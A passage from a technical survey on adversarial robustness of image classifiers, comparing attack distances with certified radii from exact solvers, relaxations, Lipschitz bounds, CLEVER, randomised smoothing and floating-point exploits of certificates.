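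Other failures involved gradients. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. This has the form of BPDA but gives the attack no useful direction. When an iterative attack stalled on obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right fix.

The results varied widely between defences. Against the defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%, close to what Tramèr and colleagues had achieved. The best agent lowered the accuracy of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence only from 85.2% to 83.7%, a much smaller drop than Zhang and colleagues had achieved.

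## Comparing the attack's distance with a certificate

When an adaptive attack fails on an image, either the image is robust or the attack is too weak, and more failed attacks can't show which. A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within its radius. If an attack succeeds, the radius of a correct certificate can't exceed the distance from the image to the adversarial example it found.

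Comparing the certified radius with the attack's distance for one image has three possible outcomes. If the radius is well below the distance, the size of the true smallest perturbation lies somewhere between them. If the two numbers are nearly equal, they determine its size almost exactly. If the attack succeeds inside the certified radius, either the certificate is false or the two tests used different models or tasks.

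### One image

Take an image on which the correct class leads the target class by 4 logits. On the shortest path to the decision boundary, the lead shrinks by 2.5 per unit of $L_2$ distance over the first unit and by 1.5 over the second, so it reaches zero at a distance of 2.

A Lipschitz constant $L$ is a limit on how fast a function can change. If the lead $g$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then

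$$g(x + \delta) \ge g(x) - L\,\|\delta\|$$

and the target class can't overtake while $\|\delta\|$ is below $g(x)/L$. If the lead falls no faster than 2.5 in any direction, the certified radius is 4/2.5 = 1.6. Suppose the Carlini-Wagner attack gets stuck at a slightly farther part of the boundary and returns 2.3.

The tester knows only that the true distance is between 1.6 and 2.3. The certificate is 0.4 below the true distance and the attack's distance is 0.3 above it, but the same two numbers would also fit a true distance of 1.6 with a poor attack, or 2.3 with a poor proof. In the earlier example of the search for $c$, the margin fell at a constant rate of 2, so the certificate would be 4/2 = 2, exactly the true distance.

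*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the general form of this bound. The constant is the largest norm of the lead's gradient, measured by the $L_2$ norm for $L_2$ perturbations and by the sum of absolute values for $L_\infty$ perturbations. The constant may hold only within some radius $R$ of the image, but then the certificate can't exceed $R$.

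An untargeted certificate is the smallest such radius over all wrong classes. If another class's logit is 6 below the correct class's, and that difference can shrink by up to 5 per unit of distance, the radius for that class is 1.2, so the untargeted certificate is 1.2 instead of 1.6. Comparing 1.2 with a targeted attack's distance of 2.3 would make the gap look wider for a reason unrelated to the quality of either method.

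The attack and the certificate also have to use the same distance measure. An $L_2$ certificate of 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an $L_\infty$ radius of only $0.25/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.0045, because small changes to all 3,072 values add up to a much larger $L_2$ distance. That radius is little more than one intensity level, so an $L_\infty$ attack that succeeds at 8/255 doesn't contradict the certificate.

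### A test set

At a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, each image falls into one of four groups. A test of 1,000 images might give these counts:

| Group | Condition | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | The clean image gets the wrong label | 50 |
| Broken | The attack's distance is at most $\varepsilon$ | 170 |
| Undecided | Neither the attack nor the proof succeeds | 180 |
| Certified | The label is right and the radius is at least $\varepsilon$ | 600 |

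The true robust accuracy is between 60% and 78%. It is 60% if every undecided image has an adversarial example within the budget, and 78% if none does. A better attack can move undecided images only into the broken group, and a better proof only into the certified group.

An image's group depends on the budget. The image with a radius of 1.6 and an attack distance of 2.3 is certified at a budget of 1.5, undecided at 2 and broken at 2.5.

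The comparison should be made image by image, since averages can hide a contradiction. For example, two images might have certified radii of 1 and 3 and attack distances of 2 and 2.5. The mean distance, 2.25, is larger than the mean radius, 2, even though the attack succeeded inside the second image's certified radius.

### How deterministic certificates work

A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, unlike one from randomised smoothing. Most methods for computing deterministic certificates assume a network built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged.

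The most precise method is an exact search. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrite the network as an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input $x$ lies between −1 and 3. They give the unit a switch $a$, which is 0 or 1, and constrain its output $y$ by

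$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le 3a, \quad y \le x + (1 - a)$$

These constraints force $y$ to be 0 when $a = 0$ and to equal $x$ when $a = 1$, as in the network. A solver then looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, or for any wrong label within a budget. Given enough time, it returns an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

The time can be very long because each switch doubles the number of combinations. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within an $L_\infty$ budget is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

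A unit needs no switch if its input can't change sign within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at a budget of 0.1. The network trained with a robust loss needed 121 switches on average and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The adversarially trained network needed 546 switches and took 136 seconds per image.

Linear relaxation saves time by letting the switch take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, a unit with input 0 should output 0, but with $a = 0.25$ the constraints allow any output up to 0.75. The relaxed problem therefore includes outputs that the network can never produce, and these errors can accumulate from layer to layer. The proof is valid if none of these outputs changes the label, but if one does, it may not correspond to any real image, and the method gives no answer.

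Interval bounds take even less computation. They compute a lowest and a highest value for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer and ignore how the units depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the correct class leads by a margin of $0.5 + h_1 - h_2$. The margin is always 0.5, but interval bounds allow $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$ at the same time, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 and no certificate. Linear relaxation expresses both units in terms of $x$ and gives a lower bound of 0.5.

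A network's Lipschitz bound is often the product of the largest stretch of each layer. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a largest stretch of 2, so the bound is 4. But the two layers together leave every perturbation unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If the lead is 4 logits and is read directly from one output coordinate, the bound gives a certified radius of 1, while the true constant gives 4.

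In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that relaxations are generally tighter than interval bounds, but that both need too much time or memory for complex networks or high-dimensional inputs. Lipschitz methods take less computation but also scale poorly to larger models.

### Which side causes the gap

The size of the gap between an attack's distance and a certified radius isn't enough to tell whether the attack or the proof is weak. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared PGD with several linear relaxations on ten MNIST images. On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified $L_\infty$ radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances PGD found.

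An exact solver can show how much of the gap between the attack's distance and the certificate comes from each. Tjeng and colleagues found the true minimum adversarial distance for 100 MNIST images on small networks with two or three layers of 20 units. The best $L_\infty$ certificate from methods that need less computation was less than half the true distance, and the shortfall was larger on the deeper network.

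They also ran the solver on whole test sets. The table gives the error under attack for five MNIST networks on which the solver reached a definite answer for every image. The first three columns of percentages are the error PGD found, the true error, and the upper bound from the best earlier certificate. The last two columns split the gap between the PGD error and the upper bound at the true error, in percentage points.

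| Training and $L_\infty$ budget | PGD | True | Certificate | Missed by PGD | Missed by the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss, 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 0.71 | 5.67 |
| Robust loss, 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Robust loss, 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| Robust loss, 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.76 | 13.51 |

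The certificate caused most of the gap on every network, but PGD's share was 11% to 16% at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and 42% at the largest budget. PGD missed almost one image in ten on the last network, so attributing the whole gap there to the certificate would be a serious mistake.

PGD mostly missed images whose true distance was close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that a designer could exploit this by training a network so that many adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, which would make the network look robust when tested with PGD even though it was still vulnerable.

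Exact search also leaves some images undecided when the solver runs out of time. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and another kind of robust training, Tjeng and colleagues limited the solver to 20 minutes per image and could only place the error under attack between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the range for the error under attack narrowed to 15.03–18.26%. Much of the original uncertainty evidently came from the difficulty of the search.

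### Networks trained to be certified

Training can make a network easier to certify. In the comparison of PGD with linear relaxations, the bounds from the two methods were within a factor of 1.5 of each other on networks trained to minimise the relaxation's bound. But a network can have a narrow gap and still be inaccurate. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way for a budget of 8/255, PGD found an error of 76.52% and the earlier certificate guaranteed an error of at most 78.52%, a difference of two points. The network already mislabelled 72.93% of clean images, so the attack and the certificate could differ only on the remaining 27.07%.

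For this reason, recent work on certified training also reports clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy for each model. Its method trains a seven-layer network to imitate another seven-layer network. The $L_\infty$ budgets are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The undecided share is AutoAttack accuracy minus certified accuracy, and if it is negative, one of the results must be wrong.

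The best way to certify a model also depends on the perturbation budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise uses distillation, with a teacher that withstands attacks but has no proof of robustness. It reports gains in line with the best recent advances in certified training for ReLU networks, but requires extra time in training or verification. Its comparison with earlier work leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Lipschitz-based methods have clearly performed best. A gap measured at 2/255 with one method therefore does not reliably predict the gap at 8/255 with another.

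### Measuring the attack against the true minimum

An exact solver can also start from a Carlini-Wagner result and measure how far it is from the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They tested an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, giving 90 cases per network and distance metric.

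For each case, they ran the attack, then used Reluplex to check whether an adversarial example existed at half that distance. Each check halved the remaining range, and they stopped when it was below 0.001. They measured perturbations with $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes), so the results don't directly cover the attack's usual $L_2$ version. The distances below are means over the cases that Reluplex finished.

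| Network and distance | Cases finished | Attack | True minimum | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $L_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the reductions of the individual cases, so it may not match the ratio of the two means. A reduction of 11.6% from the attack's distance means the attack's distance was about 13% above the minimum. The $L_1$ result for the ordinary network is weak evidence because it comes from only six cases.

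The finished cases were probably not typical either. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean $L_\infty$ distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish the cases with closer adversarial examples. The attack's error on the other 52 is unknown, although the best examples Reluplex found before running out of time lowered the mean distance over all 90 by 6%.

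Individual errors could be much larger than the averages. In many cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced these errors to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. Gradient descent found the nearest example if they first moved the image a small step towards it, but small random steps helped little.

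The attack's errors also tended to occur together on the same image. For one image of a 9, the true minimum distances for the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than the distances the attack found. Running the attack on more targets for the same image therefore doesn't give independent checks.

In the same experiment, adversarial training raised the mean true $L_\infty$ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, on the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks. The paper also calls this an improvement "by an average of 423%", but a factor of 4.2 is an increase of about 320%. Reluplex doesn't rely on gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the gain, though the proof covers only these cases on a tiny network.

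The attack's own distances rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Its error was similar on both networks, so it almost cancelled out in the ratio. An attack whose distances are consistently 13% too large can still measure the relative gain from a defence well, but not if the defence makes the attack worse. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

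Exact $L_1$ minima remained hard to compute with later methods. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could solve for the smallest $L_1$ perturbation only on its smaller MNIST networks.

### Heuristic attacks as estimates of the true distance

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using the solver of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, using three designs and three kinds of training. For each of 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, they kept the closest untargeted $L_\infty$ example found by seven methods, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD, DeepFool and random noise. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

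| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance above the true minimum, thorough settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| The same, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images within 1/255 of the true minimum, thorough settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| $R^2$ of a linear fit to the true distance, thorough settings | 0.992 | 0.997 |

These errors are smaller than the 13% from 2017, but they were measured for the whole pool of attacks, not for the Carlini-Wagner attack alone. The networks and the use of untargeted attacks also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra attacks helped. The averages leave out the 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples on which the solver didn't reach the exact minimum. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy on clean images.

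An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the true distance is an exact linear function of the attack's distance. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimates by 10% is as useful for many purposes as an exact one, because the tester can correct the overestimate. If exact runs on a network show that the attack consistently overestimates by 15%, the tester can correct an attack distance of 2.3 to an estimate of 2.0.

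The results from a pool of three attacks were nearly as predictable. The pool combined the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Brendel and Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary, and an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. With the thorough settings, its $R^2$ was 0.988 on MNIST and 0.935 on CIFAR-10. The faster settings gave 0.993 on CIFAR-10, so more computation didn't always make the results more predictable.

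The corrected distance is still an estimate and can be above or below the true distance. Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other data or other defences. On a model with masked gradients, the error could be far larger than on the networks used to fit the correction, and the tester would see no sign of it.

### The dispute over the CLEVER score

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) as a robustness score that doesn't depend on any attack and can be used on large ImageNet networks. It uses the bound $g(x)/L$ but estimates $L$ instead of proving it. The method samples many points around the image, divides them into batches, and records the largest norm of the lead's gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and uses that upper end as the estimate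 of $L$.

In the example with a true distance of 2, the exact constant is 2.5 and the certificate is 1.6. If the samples give an estimate of 2.4, the score is 1.67, slightly above the certificate but still below 2. If they capture only the gentler slope of 1.5, the score is 2.67, although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, accordingly describes CLEVER as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

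Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function that rounds each pixel up to one of 255 levels in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding barely changes the image but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and gives the network the highest possible score, as it would a constant function.

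A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The resulting function has a large Lipschitz constant, but a designer can make the chance of sampling a point on a ramp as small as desired by narrowing the ramps.

He also argued that ordinary computer arithmetic causes the same problem. Rounding makes every computed function change in small jumps, and it can reduce a saturated unit's gradient to zero. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens, so a user who sees a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate failed.

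CLEVER's designers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They compute the score from logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax. They expect the random samples to fall outside any small region where a defence masks its gradients. CLEVER is also a white-box tool, so the tester knows about a staircase function or a compression step and can use BPDA, which skips that step when computing gradients.

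The test used 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network. One version of the network added a step that reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another added JPEG compression. The table gives the mean $L_2$ scores with BPDA for three choices of target class. The last row gives the mean Carlini-Wagner distance for the same images, presumably on the network without the added step.

| Input step | Runner-up | Random target | Least likely target |
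|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Fewer bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini-Wagner distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

Neither step raised the score, so BPDA solved the problem in Goodfellow's first example. The general objection still applies, because BPDA requires the tester to know which step masks the gradients and to have a suitable replacement for it, and some models that mask their gradients have no such step.

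Weng and colleagues point out that all their scores are below the Carlini-Wagner distances, as lower bounds should be. This check can reveal that a score is too high, but passing it doesn't prove that the score is a valid lower bound. If the true minimum distance were 0.30, the attack returned 0.53 and the score were 0.36, the score would pass the check despite exceeding the true minimum.

The original CLEVER paper reported higher scores for defensively distilled networks. Large logits alone can't explain this, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the lead and its gradient by 100 and leaves the score unchanged. Carlini and Wagner also found somewhat larger distances on distilled networks, so part of the increase may be real.

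The version of CLEVER in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* never returns a score above the sampling radius $R$. If many images score exactly $R$, the tester should check for zero gradients before concluding that the network is robust. The radius may also be too small. In that case, a larger radius will raise the scores only until they reach the estimated bound.

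## Attacking randomised smoothing and finding false certificates

Exact solvers and linear relaxations can't handle networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs well. Randomised smoothing avoids this by certifying a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier. They define a smoothed classifier $g$, whose label for an image is the one that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of it:

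$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \ P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = k\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier $f$, so $f$ can have any size or design.

### The radius and the sampling behind it

Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then the label of $g$ stays the same for all $L_2$ perturbations smaller than

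$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier with the same $p_A$. This turns out to be a linear one whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For that classifier, a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the probability of the top label to

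$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, this probability is 0.91 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and exactly one half at 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, but $p_A$ alone can't justify a larger radius because the worst case reaches one half at 1.16. A real network is usually better than the worst case, and an attack on $g$ then has to go beyond $R$ to succeed.

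Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues therefore use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability. They replace $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound, chosen so that the procedure returns a false radius with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. When 990 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the bound is 0.976 and the radius is 0.99. When 99,000 of 100,000 do, the radius rises to 1.145.

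Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

With 100,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified robustness curve drops to zero at a radius of 1.91 for any network. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best model at a radius of 0.5 used $\sigma = 0.25$, certified 49% of images and had a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best model used $\sigma = 1$, certified 12% and had a clean accuracy of 44%.

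Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labelling it is much faster because about 100 noisy copies can be enough. The labelling procedure also abstains when the vote is too close. If 100 votes split between two labels, the winner needs at least 67 at $\alpha = 0.001$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on ImageNet, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

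An attacker can move an image, still within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is almost tied, and the system then often abstains. The certificate still holds, because it covers the true majority label, which the system only estimates by sampling the vote.

### Attacking the vote instead of the base network

An adversarial example for the base classifier says little about $g$, which never uses a single noise-free prediction. The attack has to change the majority, but counting votes gives no useful gradient. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, replace the votes with the network's probabilities, averaged over $m$ noisy copies:

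$$\bar F(x')_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F(x' + \varepsilon_j)_i$$

They then use PGD to maximise $-\log \bar F(x')_y$ within an $L_2$ budget. Cohen and colleagues had instead maximised the mean of $-\log F(x'+\varepsilon_j)_y$, and their attack was not effective. The two formulas differ only in whether the logarithm comes before or after the average.

The order matters because the attacker only needs a majority. Take two classes and three noisy copies, and measure how much of the gradient comes from each copy, per unit of change in its logits:

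| Probability of the correct class | Share when averaging losses | Share when averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7% | 26% |
| 0.60 | 27% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 3% |

The third noisy copy already has the wrong label, but two thirds of the gradient still comes from it when the losses are averaged. Averaging the probabilities concentrates the gradient on the second copy, whose vote is the easiest to change. Averaging the losses amounts to searching for an image that the network misclassifies under every draw of the noise, which is harder than winning the vote.

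The same average can go into the Carlini-Wagner objective, with $\log \bar F$ in place of the logits. For an untargeted attack, this gives

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\log \bar F(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} \log \bar F(x')_i,\ -\kappa\big)$$

The logarithm keeps the loss from flattening out near the clean image, as a loss on plain probabilities would.

Salman and colleagues found their attack weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier when they used one noisy copy per step. It improved as they added copies, up to about 128. With 128 copies per step, the default schedule of *l2_attack.py* would take 11.5 million forward and backward passes for one image and target. A minimum-norm attack on a smoothed classifier therefore needs a much shorter schedule, which makes poor convergence more likely.

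Salman and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs no gradients of the network. It averages the noise vectors, each multiplied by the probability the network assigns to the correct class when that noise is added to the input. This estimate is unbiased and would work even on plain votes, but the attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

As with other random defences, the tester has to check a successful attack with new noise, counting labels instead of averaging probabilities. If the correct class gets probabilities of 0.99, 0.40 and 0.40 on three noisy copies in a two-class problem, the average is 0.60, but two of the three votes are wrong. On 10,000 new copies, 5,200 votes for the wrong label are convincing evidence because that is four standard deviations above half, while 5,050 is only one.

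Salman and colleagues count abstentions as errors, so the accuracy they measure under attack rises when the classifier uses more noisy copies and so abstains less often. This is reasonable for judging a deployed system, but a tester challenging a certificate should count only images that get a clearly wrong label.

Salman and colleagues mainly used the attack for adversarial training. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, taking the best model at each radius:

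| $L_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues | With adversarial training on the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

The training improves only the base classifier, and the certificates come from the same procedure as before. The new models' certified accuracy was higher than the older models' accuracy under attack. Apart from sampling error, the new models must therefore be more robust.

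### Certificates that guide the attack

Minimum-norm attacks can also use certificates to set their step sizes. Cullen and colleagues built a two-stage attack of this kind that needs no constant $c$.

While the label is still correct, every point on the path has a certified radius within which no adversarial example exists. The attack therefore makes each step slightly longer than that radius, in the direction that narrows the gap between the two most likely classes. Once the label is wrong, the certificate guarantees that every point within the radius has the same wrong label, so the attack can move almost that far back towards the original image without checking anything in between. For example, if the current point is 2.0 from the original image and has a certified radius of 0.6, a step of 0.57 reduces the distance to 1.43. The steps get shorter as the attack approaches the boundary, because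 the certified radii shrink.

The second stage stays in the first wrong class that the attack reaches, so it may miss a closer example in another class. The table compares the attack with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all run on the smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$. The median distances cover only successful attacks, and the last column gives the median excess over the certified radius.

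| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Median distance | Excess over the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| MNIST, PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 93% | 5.46 | 364% |
| CIFAR-10, certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% |
| ImageNet, certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
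| ImageNet, PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 33.22 | 4,747% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack and PGD have similar success rates, but the new attack's distances are 7% to 10% smaller. It is also about four to six times as fast. Its larger gain on ImageNet is hard to interpret because the medians leave out failures, and the new attack failed on 37% of images while PGD failed on 18%.

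The Carlini-Wagner rows are a poor measure of that attack. Cullen and colleagues tried seven values of $c$ between 0.00001 and 3, and apparently used one value for all images in a dataset rather than searching for one per image. On ImageNet, they could use only 50 images to choose the settings for PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack's median distance was sixteen times PGD's, which suggests that $c$ was unsuitable.

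The excess over the radius also shows how tight the certificates are. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the true smallest perturbation is between 1 and 1.56 times the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a deployed system should keep both its certificates and its class probabilities secret, since anyone who knows $\sigma$ can compute the radius from those probabilities.

### When an attack succeeds inside the radius

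If an attack changes the label of $g$ at a distance of 0.8 from an image with a certified radius of 1.145, the result conflicts with the certificate. A mismatch between the two tests, sampling error and rounding are all more likely causes than a flaw in the proof, and a tester should rule them out in that order.

The attack and the certificate must use the same base classifier, the same $\sigma$ and the same pixel scale. Many networks standardise their input by subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before this step, so their radii refer to ordinary pixel values. If a program adds the noise afterwards, a radius of 1.145 is only about 0.23 in ordinary pixel values, and an attack at 0.8 would be well outside it. Another common mismatch is to attack the base classifier without noise,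 which the certificate doesn't cover.

Sampling error can produce a false certificate or make an attack appear to succeed, so both results need to be checked again with new noise. At an error rate of $\alpha = 0.001$, a test of 10,000 images should produce at most ten false certificates on average, and 40 would be far too many to attribute to chance. This rate applies to a single run, so certifying the same image 1,000 times and keeping the largest radius can raise the chance of at least one false certificate to as much as 63%.

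Sampling error can explain an attack that succeeds just inside the certified radius, but not one that succeeds at 0.8. For the label to change at that distance, $p_A$ can be at most 0.945, so at most about 94,500 of the 100,000 copies should have received the top label. The observed 99,000 is more than 60 standard deviations higher.

The formula for the worst base classifier gives a stricter check, which can reveal an error even when the attack hasn't changed the label. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the top label must keep a probability of at least 0.91 at any point 0.5 away. If that label gets only 80% of 10,000 new votes there, the certificate or the code is wrong.

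### Rounding errors that attacks can exploit

Proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can invalidate certificates from MIPVerify, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a natural image until the verifier can only just certify it. Reducing its brightness by another ten-millionth loses the certificate.
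2. Use the verifier to find the image within the $L_\infty$ budget that has the smallest margin between the correct class and its strongest competitor. This margin is close to zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches, guided by the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, until the network's computed label changes.

The third step uses the margin loss but not its gradient, which is unreliable at this scale because rounding makes the computed logits jump irregularly. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the same network's convolutions on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Each rounds differently and needs its own adversarial examples, which they found for all five. All these false certificates are for darkened images, not the originals.

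Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified images under $L_2$. For a linear classifier, they moved the image towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified radius, then sampled nearby floating-point values until one changed the label. For a ReLU network, they approached the boundary in steps of 0.00001, using a local linear approximation to choose the direction. Once the label changed, they checked whether the verifier would certify a radius equal to the distance they had found, which would make the certificate false.

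Rounding can also make the computed distance too small. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes twice, once with the distance computed by standard software and once with a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance.

| Certificate and model | False, computed distance | False, guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Exact formula, linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
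| β-CROWN (bound propagation), network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | – |
| Mixed-integer solver, network with all ReLUs active | 60.76% | – |
| Mixed-integer solver, ordinary network | 15.83% | – |
| Randomised smoothing, MNIST | Up to 21.11% | – |

The dashes mean Jin and colleagues didn't run the stricter test. That test removed most of the successes for linear classifiers, so many of the neural network results may also come from the distance calculation rather than the certificate. The smoothing result used $\alpha = 0.001$, so sampling error at that rate can't explain it.

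PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack don't find these examples, because gradients don't lead to them and some lie inside the radius only in the 13th decimal place. So if the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds at 70% of the certified radius on an ordinary network, rounding is an unlikely cause, and a programming error or a mismatch is more likely.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by about 1,000. The relative error is tiny because the radius is above $10^{16}$, but a fixed safety margin of 0.1 would still be far too small.

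Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. If a lead lies between 3.999 and 4.001 and its Lipschitz constant between 2.499 and 2.501, the safe radius is 3.999/2.501, or about 1.599, instead of 1.6. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers failed every time under both ways of counting.

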